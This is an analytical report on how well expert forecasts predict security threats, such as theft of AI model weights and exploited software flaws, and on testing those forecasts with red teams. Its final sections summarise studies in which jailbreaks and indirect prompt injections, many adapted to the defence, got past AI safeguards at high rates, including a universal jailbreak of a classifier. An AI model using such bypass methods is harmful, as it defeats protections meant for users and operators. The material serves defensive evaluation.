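A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80%, and 5 means more than 80%.

Nevo and colleagues count an attack as successful if it directly helps the attacker get closer to the weights, even if other attacks must follow. An OC3 group's score of 4 for bribery therefore means a 60–80% chance of making that kind of progress, not of stealing the weights. Bribing an engineer for a password that opens a server closer to the weights counts as a success even if the group gets no further, but running code on a random employee's laptop with no useful permissions doesn't.

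The company also can't multiply the scores along a route to get the chance of a complete theft, because the score for each attack by definition includes the attacker's ability to carry out any earlier attacks it requires. Suppose a group must get into the office network before it can reach an isolated one. The score for reaching the isolated network already allows for the chance of failing at the office network, so multiplying the two scores would count that obstacle twice.

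The scores also reflect attackers' willingness, which sometimes matters more than their ability. Seizing a data centre by military force scores 1 for OC4 and 2 for OC5, the lowest score in each column. Yet Nevo and colleagues think states would not find such an attack very difficult, since their forces train for much harder targets. The scores are probably low because an open attack would have severe consequences and invite retaliation. If a war removed states' reluctance, the scores could rise even if their skills stayed the same.

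The most important assumption for the company is that the victim is an average technology company with only widely available security. Where an attack vector targeted a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the experts assumed that the victim had it. Attacks on a better-protected company should be less likely to succeed, but the table doesn't show how much less likely. The company wants to know how much it would reduce the risk of bribery by adding background checks and the risk of an exploit by patching faster, but it can't work out either from the chance of success against a poorly protected firm.

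It is also unclear which attacker the scores describe. A note under the table refers to an arbitrary member of each class, but the explanation refers to the member most capable of that attack. This matters most for OC3, which includes both criminal gangs and insiders. If the explanation is right, the score for walking up to a sensitive machine may describe an employee, while the score for exploiting a zero-day may describe a gang. The OC3 column would then combine the strengths of several attackers, which no real group might have together.

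### How one point changes the defences

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the matching class of attacker. For SL1 to SL4, the aim is a system that will probably stop most or all operations by those attackers. For SL5, the aim is only a system that one could plausibly claim would stop most of them. Nevo and colleagues used the scores to help assign defences to levels, putting a defence against a particular vector in the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for that vector.

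Bribery scores 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5 for the five classes, so defences against it start at SL3. The measures at that level include:

- letting fewer people access the weights;
- making authorised staff work through software that makes the weights hard to copy;
- requiring more than one person to approve sensitive actions;
- monitoring how staff use the weights;
- running a programme to detect insider threats, and having a red team test the company against them.

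SL2 leaves out insider threats, although Nevo and colleagues call them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level.

If bribery scored 2 instead of 1 for an OC2 attacker, the rule would move these defences down to SL2, so a company worried only about lone professionals would need them too. A rise in the experts' estimate from 19% to 21% could be enough to change the score. Cutting the OC3 score from 4 to 2 would leave the defences at SL3, even though the average estimate would fall by at least half if the old and new averages were near the middle of their ranges.

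Many vectors are close to this threshold. For each level, the table shows how many vectors first score above 1 and how many of those score exactly 2. It also shows how many independent layers of security the level requires, so that one failure doesn't expose the weights.

| Level | Vectors that first score above 1 | Those with a first score of exactly 2 | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | 10 | 7 | Not specified |
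| SL2 | 5 | 5 | Not specified |
| SL3 | 14 | 10 | 2 |
| SL4 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| SL5 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

For 28 of the 38 vectors, lowering a single score by one point would move the vector up a level or, in the case of military takeover, remove it from all five levels. The researchers say in one place that eight vectors are out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for stronger attackers, but in another that about a dozen are feasible only for states, and their table of scores has nine.

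The rule also doesn't account for how small chances add up. Ten vectors with a 10% chance each would all score 1. If attackers tried all ten and the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. One OC2 attacker with $10,000 could not try every vector, but many such attackers together might. Nevo and colleagues note that repeated attempts raise the overall chance.

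The researchers based the levels partly on the scores. They also revised each level's list of defences over several rounds of consultation and allowed for how defences work together. Military takeover is the only attack vector that first counts at SL5, yet SL5 requires eight layers of security and a completely isolated network for weights that are not in production use. Nevo and colleagues think no company can currently achieve SL5. The experts' views on how much protection is enough against a determined state must have shaped this level more than the scoring rule did.

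### Where the experts agreed and disagreed

The experts largely agreed about digital attacks and about attackers in OC1 to OC3. They disagreed more about physical, supply-chain and human routes, and about attackers in OC4 and OC5. This pattern is consistent with experts learning from feedback, since they get far more of it on ordinary break-ins than on state operations.

Some of the agreement about weak attackers may come from how coarse the scale is. Two experts who put an amateur's chance of success at 1% and 19% would both answer 1 and seem to agree. Of the 38 vectors, 28 score 1 for OC1 and 23 score 1 for OC2. The scale can't explain all of the agreement, because opinions on OC3 were also fairly close and only nine vectors score 1 there.

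The experts agreed that insiders pose a serious risk, but they gave very different ratings to attacks that rely on people, such as bribing an employee or planting a job applicant. These findings are compatible, because people can agree that a company should worry about its staff while disagreeing about how often such attacks would succeed. The agreement is a reason for a company to include bribery in its threat model, but it doesn't support a particular probability of success.

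Most experts agreed that nobody could be very sure how feasible AI-specific attacks were. The scores don't show this uncertainty. Getting a model to run an attacker's code through a crafted prompt scores 4 for OC3, the same as exploiting a known software flaw, although security staff have far more experience with software flaws. Nevo and colleagues do mark seven attack vectors whose nature could change very quickly, including all five AI-specific ones.

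Some disagreements may come from the experts' different careers. In RAND's later study of how companies can protect their training techniques, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts about advanced physical defences, such as rooms that block electronic signals. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that these were necessary or worth the cost, while most experts from the intelligence community thought they were essential against states.

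If opinions differ by profession, the average depends on whom the organisers invite. Suppose 26 members of a panel of 32 come from companies and give a physical attack by an OC4 group a score of 1, while six come from intelligence agencies and give it a 4. The average is 1.56, which rounds to 2, so SL4 requires a defence against the attack. If the panel had 29 company experts and three intelligence experts giving the same scores, the average would be 1.28, which rounds to 1, and SL4 would not require a defence. Publishing separate averages for each profession would let readers see this effect.

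The experts also disagreed about defences, mainly about the levels above SL3. They broadly agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should include and differed moderately on SL3. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every class of attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some insisted that a company must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others called this unnecessary or impractical.

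The experts agreed more on which measures belong in each level than on which matter most, which is a problem for a company that can afford only one major improvement. The SL3 list includes both of the company's proposals in some form, since it covers faster patching and protection against insiders, but does not rank them. A separate storage network appears only at SL4. The company can use the study to check for missing defences, but will get little help from it in deciding which one to buy first.

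### Errors in both directions

Nevo and colleagues warn that their assessments may underestimate the threat. Their list of attacks probably leaves out some that security experts don't know about, especially those that states have developed in secret. New tools can also make an existing attack easier. Experts will underestimate states in particular if they judge them by publicly known attacks, or count the full cost of developing a tool that a state already has.

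Most of RAND's analysis of state attackers also assumes a foreign government acting in secret. But a company may be based in a country whose intelligence services act against domestic organisations, using legal powers or physical force that a foreign service would find hard to use there. That company would have more trouble protecting its weights than the scores suggest.

Other features of the method could make the scores too high for a particular company. The assumed victim has only basic security, and the attacker may be the most capable in its class. The published examples are mostly successes, which are easier to find than failed attempts, so experts who reason from famous cases may overestimate the chance of success. Nevo and colleagues concentrate on reasons the scores may be too low, but those reasons are strongest for state attackers, and the scores could well be too high for a criminal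 gang attacking a well-defended company.

### A second panel with a different target

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published a study on "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. They reuse the OC1 to OC5 classes unchanged and sort 44 attack vectors into the same nine categories. They describe 38 as inherited from the earlier study and six as new, such as looking over someone's shoulder or drawing secrets out of an employee in casual conversation. The 38 are not identical to the earlier ones; for example, password cracking is no longer listed, and seduction has a separate entry.

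Twenty experts took part, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten by completing worksheets. Three had expertise in attacks that work through people. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

The 2024 and 2026 results differ greatly for weak attackers. In 2024, all five human routes scored 1 for OC1, as did software supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that the company builds into its own code). In 2026, the experts rated human threats in general as highly feasible for every class of attacker, and software supply-chain attacks as feasible even for OC1.

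The earlier scores could still be right, because the 2026 experts did not rate the theft of weights again. The scores might differ partly because a departing employee can remember a training technique but not terabytes of weights. The panel also had different members, which might have affected the scores.

The scales may differ too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say in one chapter that the experts rated feasibility from 1 to 5, and in another that the experts gave one of two answers, which the researchers combined and converted to a five-point scale. If the second account is right and the conversion used the share of experts who answered "feasible", a 5 would measure agreement among the experts rather than the probability of success. Twenty experts who all saw a 30% chance of success might all call the attack feasible, which would produce a 5 on this scale but a 2 on the 2024 scale.

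The researchers also calculated "gap scores", which compare how capable experts think attackers are with how well they think the defences work. The scores can show which levels the panel considers too weak or too strong. But both estimates are opinions, so a panel that overestimated attackers and defences equally would see no gap. The study also largely follows the 2024 method, and two researchers, Sella Nevo and Henry Bradley, worked on both, so it is not an independent check on that method.

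Companies that follow the 2026 study still depend on the 2024 security levels, because the study's own levels, ISL1 to ISL5, add measures to those in SL1 to SL5. Any gap in the 2024 lists therefore remains unless the new measures close it, and they only partly close the gap for insider threats. Under the 2024 rule, a panel that considered human threats highly feasible for amateurs would have placed defences against them at the lowest level. ISL2 adds security training and exit procedures for departing staff, but screening of new employees and monitoring for unusual behaviour start only at ISL3.

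## How accurate security forecasts have been

Nobody can yet check RAND's scores against a count of real thefts of model weights. But security specialists, intelligence analysts and amateur forecasters have made thousands of other predictions whose outcomes are now known. The company can use their record to decide how far to trust its experts, as long as it compares each result with the score someone who knew very little would have got.

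### How the Brier score works

The usual measure for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score. It is the squared-difference score that Gomez and colleagues used, averaged over N forecasts with stated probabilities f and outcomes o (1 for yes, 0 for no):

B = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

In the Baltic exercise, 33.1% of the red team's attempts succeeded, while the model fitted to the experts' answers predicted 80.5%. Forecasting 80.5% for every attempt would give a squared error of (1 − 0.805)² = 0.038 for each success and 0.805² = 0.648 for each failure. The average would be 0.331 × 0.038 + 0.669 × 0.648 = 0.446, much worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

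This comparison is unfair if the experts were predicting whether a whole series of attempts would succeed. A series could succeed about 80% of the time, which would make their forecast look very accurate.

| Constant forecast | If each attempt counts (33.1% succeed) | If a series of attempts counts (about 80% succeed) |
|---|---|---|
| 80.5% | 0.446 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The actual success rate | 0.221 | 0.16 |

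Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, split the score into three parts:

B = V − D + C

V depends only on p, the share of events that happen. It equals p(1 − p), which is also the score for always forecasting p. D measures discrimination, or how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. C measures the gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies, so it is zero for a calibrated forecaster. The constant forecast of 80.5% has no discrimination, so D is zero and the score is V + C = 0.221 + 0.225 = 0.446.

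Rare events make V small and can make a poor forecaster look good. If 2% of the forecast events happen, someone who answers 2% every time scores about 0.02, even if they can't tell likely events from unlikely ones.

### Which software flaws attackers will exploit

The longest records of security forecasts concern software exploits. In October 2008 Microsoft began rating each flaw it patched from 1 to 3, where 1 meant that reliable exploit code was likely within 30 days. ITBusiness.ca (2009) reported the results for the first half of 2009.

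| Microsoft's rating | Flaws | Exploited within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 11 |
| 2 or 3 | 46 | 0 |

Microsoft's experts missed nothing, but 30 of their 41 warnings (73%) were false alarms. The pattern was similar in the first month. According to DV Hardware, exploit code appeared within two weeks for four of the nine flaws with the top rating and none of the nine with the middle rating.

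Microsoft's experts could tell in 2009 which flaws were more dangerous, but they overstated how likely an exploit was. All eleven flaws that were exploited were in their top group, which would have had about a one in 9,000 chance of happening if the ratings had been unrelated to the outcomes. One security manager called the result worse than a coin toss, but that comparison overlooks how well the ratings separated the flaws. The share of correct calls is also misleading. Microsoft was right about 57 of the 87 flaws (66%), while someone who predicted that no flaw would be exploited would have been right about 76 (87%) without identifying any of the dangerous ones.

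Microsoft replied that attackers could have exploited the other 30 flaws reliably, and that the index assesses what is possible. However, the index's own definition was about what was likely in the next 30 days. Microsoft now acknowledges that a flaw that is easy to exploit reliably may never be exploited.

Allowing more time doesn't remove the false alarms. In *Expected Exploitability*, Suciu, Nelson and colleagues (2021) checked 1,100 Microsoft flaws for a working exploit within a year of disclosure. At every alarm threshold, at most 45% of the alarms were right. The best figure was also 45% for Red Hat's severity ratings, on 3,030 flaws, and 19% for the exploitability part of version 3 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the industry's standard severity score. The true figures may be higher, because attackers can keep an exploit secret. Suciu and colleagues note that experts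 have also missed important flaws, as when their advice on which patches to install first initially left out the flaw behind the WannaCry and NotPetya worms of 2017.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a statistical model, predicts which flaws attackers will exploit much better than severity scores do. Each day, it estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a published flaw somewhere in the next 30 days. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares it with the common rule of fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or higher. The company helps develop EPSS, so its figures are not independent.

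| Rule | Share of all flaws to fix | Share of exploited flaws caught | False alarms among the flaws to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or higher | 50.7% | 74.6% | 94% |
| EPSS version 4, threshold set to catch about as many | 6% | About 75% | 53% |

Fixing a random half of all flaws would catch about half of the exploited ones, so the severity rule is only about one and a half times as good as chance. EPSS is about twelve times as good as chance.

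The latest version of EPSS, version 5, came out on 15 June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 flaws. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a score of 0.633 for ranking exploited flaws above the rest, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. A random ranking would score about 0.025, and a perfect ranking would score 1. The announcement gives no hit rate or false alarm rate, so the figures for version 4 are still the more useful guide.

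*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) reports that version 3 scored 0.78 on what appears to be the same measure. The lower score since then doesn't mean that the model has got worse, because scores also depend on what counts as an attack, and the developers have since added malware activity to their record of exploitation. Empirical Security's *EPSS* attributes changes between versions 3 and 4 mainly to such shifts in the data.

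Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, independently tested EPSS on 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. Fewer than 20% of the flaws that later entered the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities had an EPSS probability above 50% at any time before they were listed. Koscinski and colleagues conclude that EPSS rarely predicts exploitation.

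That goes too far, because accurate probabilities of rare events are mostly low. If 1,000 flaws each have a 2% chance of exploitation, about 20 will be exploited, none with a forecast above 50%. But the result shows that a company that waited for a 50% forecast before patching would usually be too late. *Ties at the Top* (2026) points out that a listing date doesn't show when attacks began, so the company could be even later than the dates suggest. CVSS tended to give higher scores to the flaws that attackers later exploited, but fixing every flaw in its top three score bands would have meant fixing more than half of the 600.

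The company could use EPSS to decide which known flaws to patch first, but it could not treat an EPSS probability of 10% as its own risk, because EPSS forecasts attacks on anyone in the world. EPSS also scores only published flaws, so it can't help with the zero-days that a well-funded attacker might use.

### Intelligence analysts

The company's other worry depends on what people will decide to do, and predicting that is closer to the work of intelligence analysts. Mandel and Barnes scored forecasts by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government between March 2005 and December 2011. In internal versions of their reports, the analysts gave numerical probabilities for their predictions, such as a one in ten chance that either of two countries would decide to start an offensive war within six months. Two experts from outside the analysts' division then judged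 what had happened.

The 1,514 forecasts had a mean Brier score of 0.074. Always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.240, so the analysts did far better than that:

0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074

Most of the improvement came from discrimination (0.182), and the calibration error was small (0.016). The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. They explained 76% of the variation in outcomes. The best political forecasters in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock explained about 20%, but they answered different questions.

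Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not, but they were no better at stating the right level of confidence. In the surveys of security specialists, experience also did not predict calibration.

Unlike most of the experts in the Australian aircraft study, the Canadian analysts were underconfident. Events they called likely happened even more often than they said, and events they called unlikely happened less often. Mandel and Barnes corrected this by moving each forecast f towards 0 or 1:

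t = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

With a = 2.2, the correction changes a forecast of 75% to 92%. It cut the typical gap between forecasts and frequencies from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. Mandel and Barnes chose a using the same forecasts they then corrected, so the gain on new forecasts would probably be smaller. They also warn other organisations to study their own forecasting record before copying the correction. If the company's experts are overconfident, the correction would make their forecasts worse.

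The results did not depend much on which forecasts the researchers left out. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts had no clear outcome, usually because the wording was too vague. Giving those outcomes partial marks raised the mean score to 0.090. Some forecasts used words such as "could" instead of a number, and treating them as 50% gave a score of 0.097.

The analysts' working conditions may explain part of their success. Managers reviewed each forecast, colleagues often commented on it, and the analyst had to defend it to sceptical readers. The analysts also wrote their own predictions, so they could leave out matters they had no basis for judging. A panel that answers a company's questions has less freedom to do this.

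### Forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, everyone answers the same questions, set by the organisers, which makes people easier to compare. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) covers more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 world events over two years. Some people were consistently more accurate than others, so good results were not just luck. The more accurate forecasters tended to have higher cognitive ability, know more about politics and be more open-minded. Training in probability and working in teams that discussed their reasons were also associated with better results.

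The company could train its experts before a panel, and the evidence for doing so is encouraging. Bryant cites research in which training taught about 85% of people to give 90% confidence ranges that contained the truth about 90% of the time.

Tournaments on cyberattacks are much smaller. *Findings From the White Hat Cyber Forecasting Tournament* (Brooks, Rosenzweig and Beck, 2023) describes one that ran for over a year on the forecasting site Metaculus. It had 43 questions, such as whether a cyberattack on satellite navigation would become public by a given date. Of the 31 yes-or-no questions with a clear answer, 30 ended in "no". The crowd gave the correct answer a probability above 50% on 28 of the 31, but answering "no" every time would have been right on 30.

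Metaculus used a log score instead of the Brier score. The score is 1 + log₂(p), where p is the probability given to what happened, so higher is better and a forecast of 50% scores 0. The crowd averaged 0.43, and a version that gave more weight to forecasters with good records averaged 0.64. Both beat the site's usual averages of 0.29 and 0.33.

The questions may have been easier. A person who gave every event a 10% chance would have averaged about 0.75 on the 31 questions. Metaculus included one extra question in its averages, and this person would still have averaged 0.65 after getting that one wrong. Nobody knew beforehand that nearly every answer would be "no", but most of the questions asked about dramatic events, which rarely happen, and forecasters who gave more weight to that would have done better. The tournament therefore provides little evidence that the crowd could predict which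 attacks would happen.

On the five scored questions about quantities or dates, the crowd's average score was about half the site's usual one. Five questions are too few to prove anything, but SaferAI's experts also found quantities harder to agree on than probabilities. Another six questions had no clear answer, in several cases because a security company had stopped publishing the statistic that was supposed to settle them.

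The White Hat tournament had no separate group of security experts to compare with the crowd. Brooks and colleagues recommend including one in future tournaments. *Previous Forecasts*, by magoo, provides some evidence on specialists. It lists results for panels that the organiser recruited, at least one of which was mostly security professionals. The published average Brier score of 0.289 covers twelve of the fourteen scored forecasts. It can't be compared with 0.25, because some of the scores use a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2.

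The panels did very well on whether attackers would exploit a critical flaw in the Chrome or Firefox browser in a given period. The answer to all four of those questions was "no", and the scores ranged from 0.0003 to 0.066. The forecasters had years of data on browser flaws to start from. But they greatly overestimated the chance that a worm would spread through the Log4j flaw within 90 days, which didn't happen (0.860), and greatly underestimated the chance that thieves would take more than $100 million from a decentralised finance network, which did (0.651). A 50% forecast would have scored better on both questions, on either version of the score. Because the two errors were in opposite directions, the company could not fix both by moving every forecast the same way.

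### What questions about AI companies lack

None of the results so far tests a forecast about the theft of model weights or how long it takes to break a model's safeguards. Accurate forecasts on other questions are only weak evidence that forecasts on these would be accurate, because these questions lack most of the features that made the others easier to forecast and check.

| Feature | Forecasts with a record | "Will criminals bribe one of our engineers and copy the weights?" |
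|---|---|---|
| Similar past cases | Thousands of flaws, decades of political events | Few or none on record |
| Outcome | Usually public | The thief hides it, and the victim may never find out or may keep quiet |
| Deadline | Often 30 days to a year | A state's operation can last for years |
| Condition | None, since Mandel and Barnes left out all "if" forecasts | Often asks what would happen if a group decided to attack |
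| Feedback | Enough outcomes to reveal steady errors | Perhaps a single case in a whole career |

Secrecy affects even questions that have a clear answer. The 58 forecasters on Good Judgment Open's *Will the US publicly accuse Iran of committing an act of cyberwar* gave an 11% chance that this would happen before 2026, and the question closed as "no". That gave them an excellent Brier score of 0.012 (0.11²). But they were forecasting a public accusation, and Iran could have attacked without one. The RAND Forecasting Initiative similarly required credible public reporting for a question about AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure in G20 countries by July 2026. Organisers need such rules to settle questions, but forecasters can score well under them while being wrong about what attackers did.

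Undetected thefts could reverse experts' scores. Suppose thieves copy model weights from two of ten companies in a year and nobody notices. An expert who gave each company a 20% chance of theft would be perfectly calibrated, but would get a Brier score of 0.04 on the public record, where lower is better. An expert who gave each a 1% chance would score 0.0001. A company that chose experts by these scores would pick the less accurate one.

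### Forecasts of AI progress and human effort

A forecast about human attackers also depends on the tools they will have, and people who forecast AI have tended to underestimate its progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people who made forecasts in 2022. Some were experts in subjects such as AI or pandemics, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasting. The two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

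The groups differed on AI. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group gave to the results that language models later achieved on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

If each result counts as a yes-or-no event, these group forecasts have average Brier scores of 0.50 for the experts and 0.77 for the superforecasters. Three benchmarks are a small sample, and because they are related, a single surprise about language models could explain all three results. But both groups erred in the same direction, even though the superforecasters had a good general record. In 2026 the institute reported that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

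When experts estimate how long a gang would need to find and exploit a flaw, they assume some level of help from AI. If they expect too little AI progress, their estimate will be too high by the time the company acts on it. It is unclear by how much, because a better benchmark score doesn't translate directly into faster attacks. The company could ask its experts which AI tools they assume the attackers have, and ask again when better ones appear. Underestimating AI progress probably matters less for bribery, where the attacker still has to find an employee willing to take the money.

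Checking an estimate of effort also requires a measured time, which long tasks often lack. METR, a research organisation, measures what AI systems can do by how long the same tasks take skilled people. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, it stated that only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times. The times for the other 26 are estimates.

Measuring long tasks is expensive because it means paying skilled people for days of work, and some of them will fail. Stealing model weights could take months. If one expert estimates that a step would take 40 hours and another estimates 60, the estimates alone don't show which is closer. To find out, a company would have to pay a team to attempt the step and log its hours.

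## Testing expert predictions with red teams

A company can check its experts' estimates by hiring a red team to attempt a theft and log its hours. The comparison is fair only if the experts record their estimates before the test starts. The test must also resemble the attack the company fears for the comparison to be useful.

### Writing down the predictions first

Suppose the company plans to hire teams of four to copy a dummy weights file within 30 days. It first asks each expert for predictions about the real threat, such as a gang of ten with $1 million, and gives the predictions to someone outside the project to keep. It then fixes the test's goal, access, time, pay, recruitment, stopping rule and judge. Before the teams start, the experts make a second set of predictions, this time about the test. The gap between an expert's two predictions shows how much easier or harder they think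 the test is than the real attack. The company then runs the test and scores the second set against the results.

Collecting predictions before the red team starts guards against hindsight. After a team gets in through a contractor's backup copy, engineers who never thought of that route may remember it as obvious. The people who write the rules should not see the predictions, because someone who wants the panel to look good could shorten the deadline. Holm and colleagues collected their estimates before the Baltic exercise but left open what counted as one attack, so nobody can tell how wrong the estimates were.

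A test with one red team is weak evidence about which expert predicts better. Suppose expert A gives each team a 10% chance of success, expert B gives 45%, and B is exactly right. A single team will fail 55% of the time, and A will then get the better Brier score. With five teams, A still scores better whenever at most one succeeds, which happens 26% of the time.

The company can learn more from each team by also asking the experts to predict quantities, such as the hours needed to get into the office network, reach the storage servers and copy the file. Teams that run out of time also help test these predictions. If a team spends 400 hours without reaching the storage servers, an expert who was 95% sure that 200 hours would be enough was wrong. Leaving such teams out would make attacks look quicker than they are. The company can later use the results as seed questions for another panel.

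### How the rules change the result

Every rule can make a test easier or harder than a real attack.

| Rule | Easier than a real attack if | Harder than a real attack if |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The organisers pick a weak target | Only one exact result counts, though a thief could profit from others |
| Access | Testers get information that an outsider would have to find | Testers must leave staff, suppliers and buildings alone |
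| Time | Defenders don't react during the test | Testers have weeks, while a state can take years |
| Pay | A prize draws in hundreds of people at once | The prize is tiny compared with the value of the weights |
| Recruitment | Testers already know the system | The most skilled people don't apply |
| Stopping rule | The test runs until somebody succeeds | The test ends before slow methods can work |
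| Judge | Testers hear how close they came, or score with worthless results | The judge misses real successes |

Most published tests with human attackers examine whether people can make a model misbehave, not whether they can steal its weights. In a jailbreak, a user words a request in a way that gets past the model's safeguards. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an e-mail. These tests still show how much a test's rules affect its results.

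*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest on a platform run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. Participants saw the whole conversation their text would be inserted into and knew the exact action they had to trigger. Real attackers would have to find this out, so Dziemian and colleagues call the participants' success rates an upper bound for single-step attacks. The bound doesn't cover longer attacks, because participants couldn't adapt to the agent's replies within one attack.

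Knowledge of the defence can matter as much as knowledge of the target. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran attack software against MELON, a published defence against prompt injection. The software succeeded in 76% of cases without information about how MELON works, and in 95% with it. They also ran a contest for human attackers that rewarded ingenuity by taking points off for long attacks, although criminals have no reason to keep their attacks short.

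Pay affects who takes part and how long they persist. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get past its constitutional classifiers, filters that block requests and answers about weapons of mass destruction. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) estimates that participants spent 4,720 hours trying (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $20 an hour. A penetration tester could earn more elsewhere, and the attackers RAND classes as OC3 have a budget of $1 million.

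Recruitment limited who took part in the same test. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, partly on the basis of experience and ethical judgement, and 183 were active. Skill also varies greatly among participants. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, three people attempted all 29 combinations of task, model and defence that the attack software also faced. One person succeeded on 75% of them, the software succeeded on 69%, and the other two people did worse than the software.

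A large crowd and a hired team test different predictions. If each of 500 participants independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. That success would show that somebody can carry out the attack, but an expert who predicted that a given team would probably fail would still be right.

Stopping a red-team test at the first success inflates the measured success rate on average. Suppose each team has a 10% chance of breaking in, and the company hires one team after another until one succeeds. If it reports the success rate as one divided by the number of teams hired, that rate will average about 26%. Fixing the number of teams in advance avoids this bias.

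The way answers are graded can change the result even when the attacks stay the same. Sharma and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it scored at least half as many points as a typical answer from a model without safeguards. By that standard, nine of the 113 reports had successful answers to more than six of the ten questions. When they required about as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report had more than five. Many of the highest-scoring reports exploited the marking scheme, for example with very long answers that happened to touch on many of its items. So some apparent successes would have been of little use to a criminal.

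A success rate can also change depending on which attempts are counted. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, participants made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them to the judges, who accepted 8,648. The success rate was therefore 3.2% per attempt or 12.8% per submission. If an expert predicted 10% without specifying which rate they meant, the prediction would be about three times too high per attempt but slightly too low per submission.

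### What defenders claimed and what attackers achieved

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but they had mostly tried fixed lists of known attacks or attack software not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. The table shows some of their results with software that keeps revising its attacks.

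| Model and defence | Success with known attacks | Success with adaptive software |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini, no added defence | 0% | 75% |
| GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting | 0% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with MELON | 0% | 89% |
| MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection | 5% | 96% |

A score of 0% against known attacks was therefore almost useless to a company for judging the threat from a determined attacker. An expert who relied on the developers' figures to predict what skilled people would achieve would have been badly wrong, though those figures were not forecasts. Results also depended on the underlying model. With GPT-5 Mini, the software succeeded in 47% to 81% of cases, depending on the defence, so an expert could not safely predict a success rate above 90% for every system either.

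More than 500 people took part in the contest, and at least one of them succeeded on each of the 29 combinations. Together they had an advantage over the software because up to several hundred people attempted each combination, while the software had one run. Nasr and colleagues say that several independent runs would probably have improved its results.

In the contest, people succeeded on 9.3% of their submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a filter called PromptGuard, and on 23.8% with it. The rate was higher with the filter for five of the six models. A filter that removes suspicious text is unlikely to help attackers, so the difference probably comes from who tried each version, how hard they tried and what they had already learned. Success rates from open contests are therefore a poor way to measure how much a defence helps.

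*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers at Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes the largest of these contests by number of attempts. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make AI agents break their operators' rules, competing for a share of $171,800 in prize money. They attacked 22 models in 44 simulated settings, without knowing which model was which. Software judged the attacks first, and experts from the British and American government institutes decided appeals. More than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded, and every model failed on every type of forbidden behaviour.

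Dziemian and colleagues describe a later contest with newer models, 464 participants and $40,000 in prizes. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants defeated Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scored scenarios but Opus 4.5 in only 13. Opus 4.5 was harder to attack, but an attacker who can keep trying has more than a 0.5% chance of defeating it.

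Anthropic's tests show how many hours a break takes, which neither contest does. They also show how a claim can change as testing continues. In the test of the first version, participants tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all questions in a dangerous subject. After the estimated 4,720 hours, no reported jailbreak had produced answers to all ten questions, even at half the normal level of detail. But that version was impractical because it refused about 44% of ordinary users' traffic.

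In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a demonstration version with eight questions. It withstood attacks for five days, according to *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's web page about the project. Of 339 active participants, four got through all eight, and one of them used a universal jailbreak.

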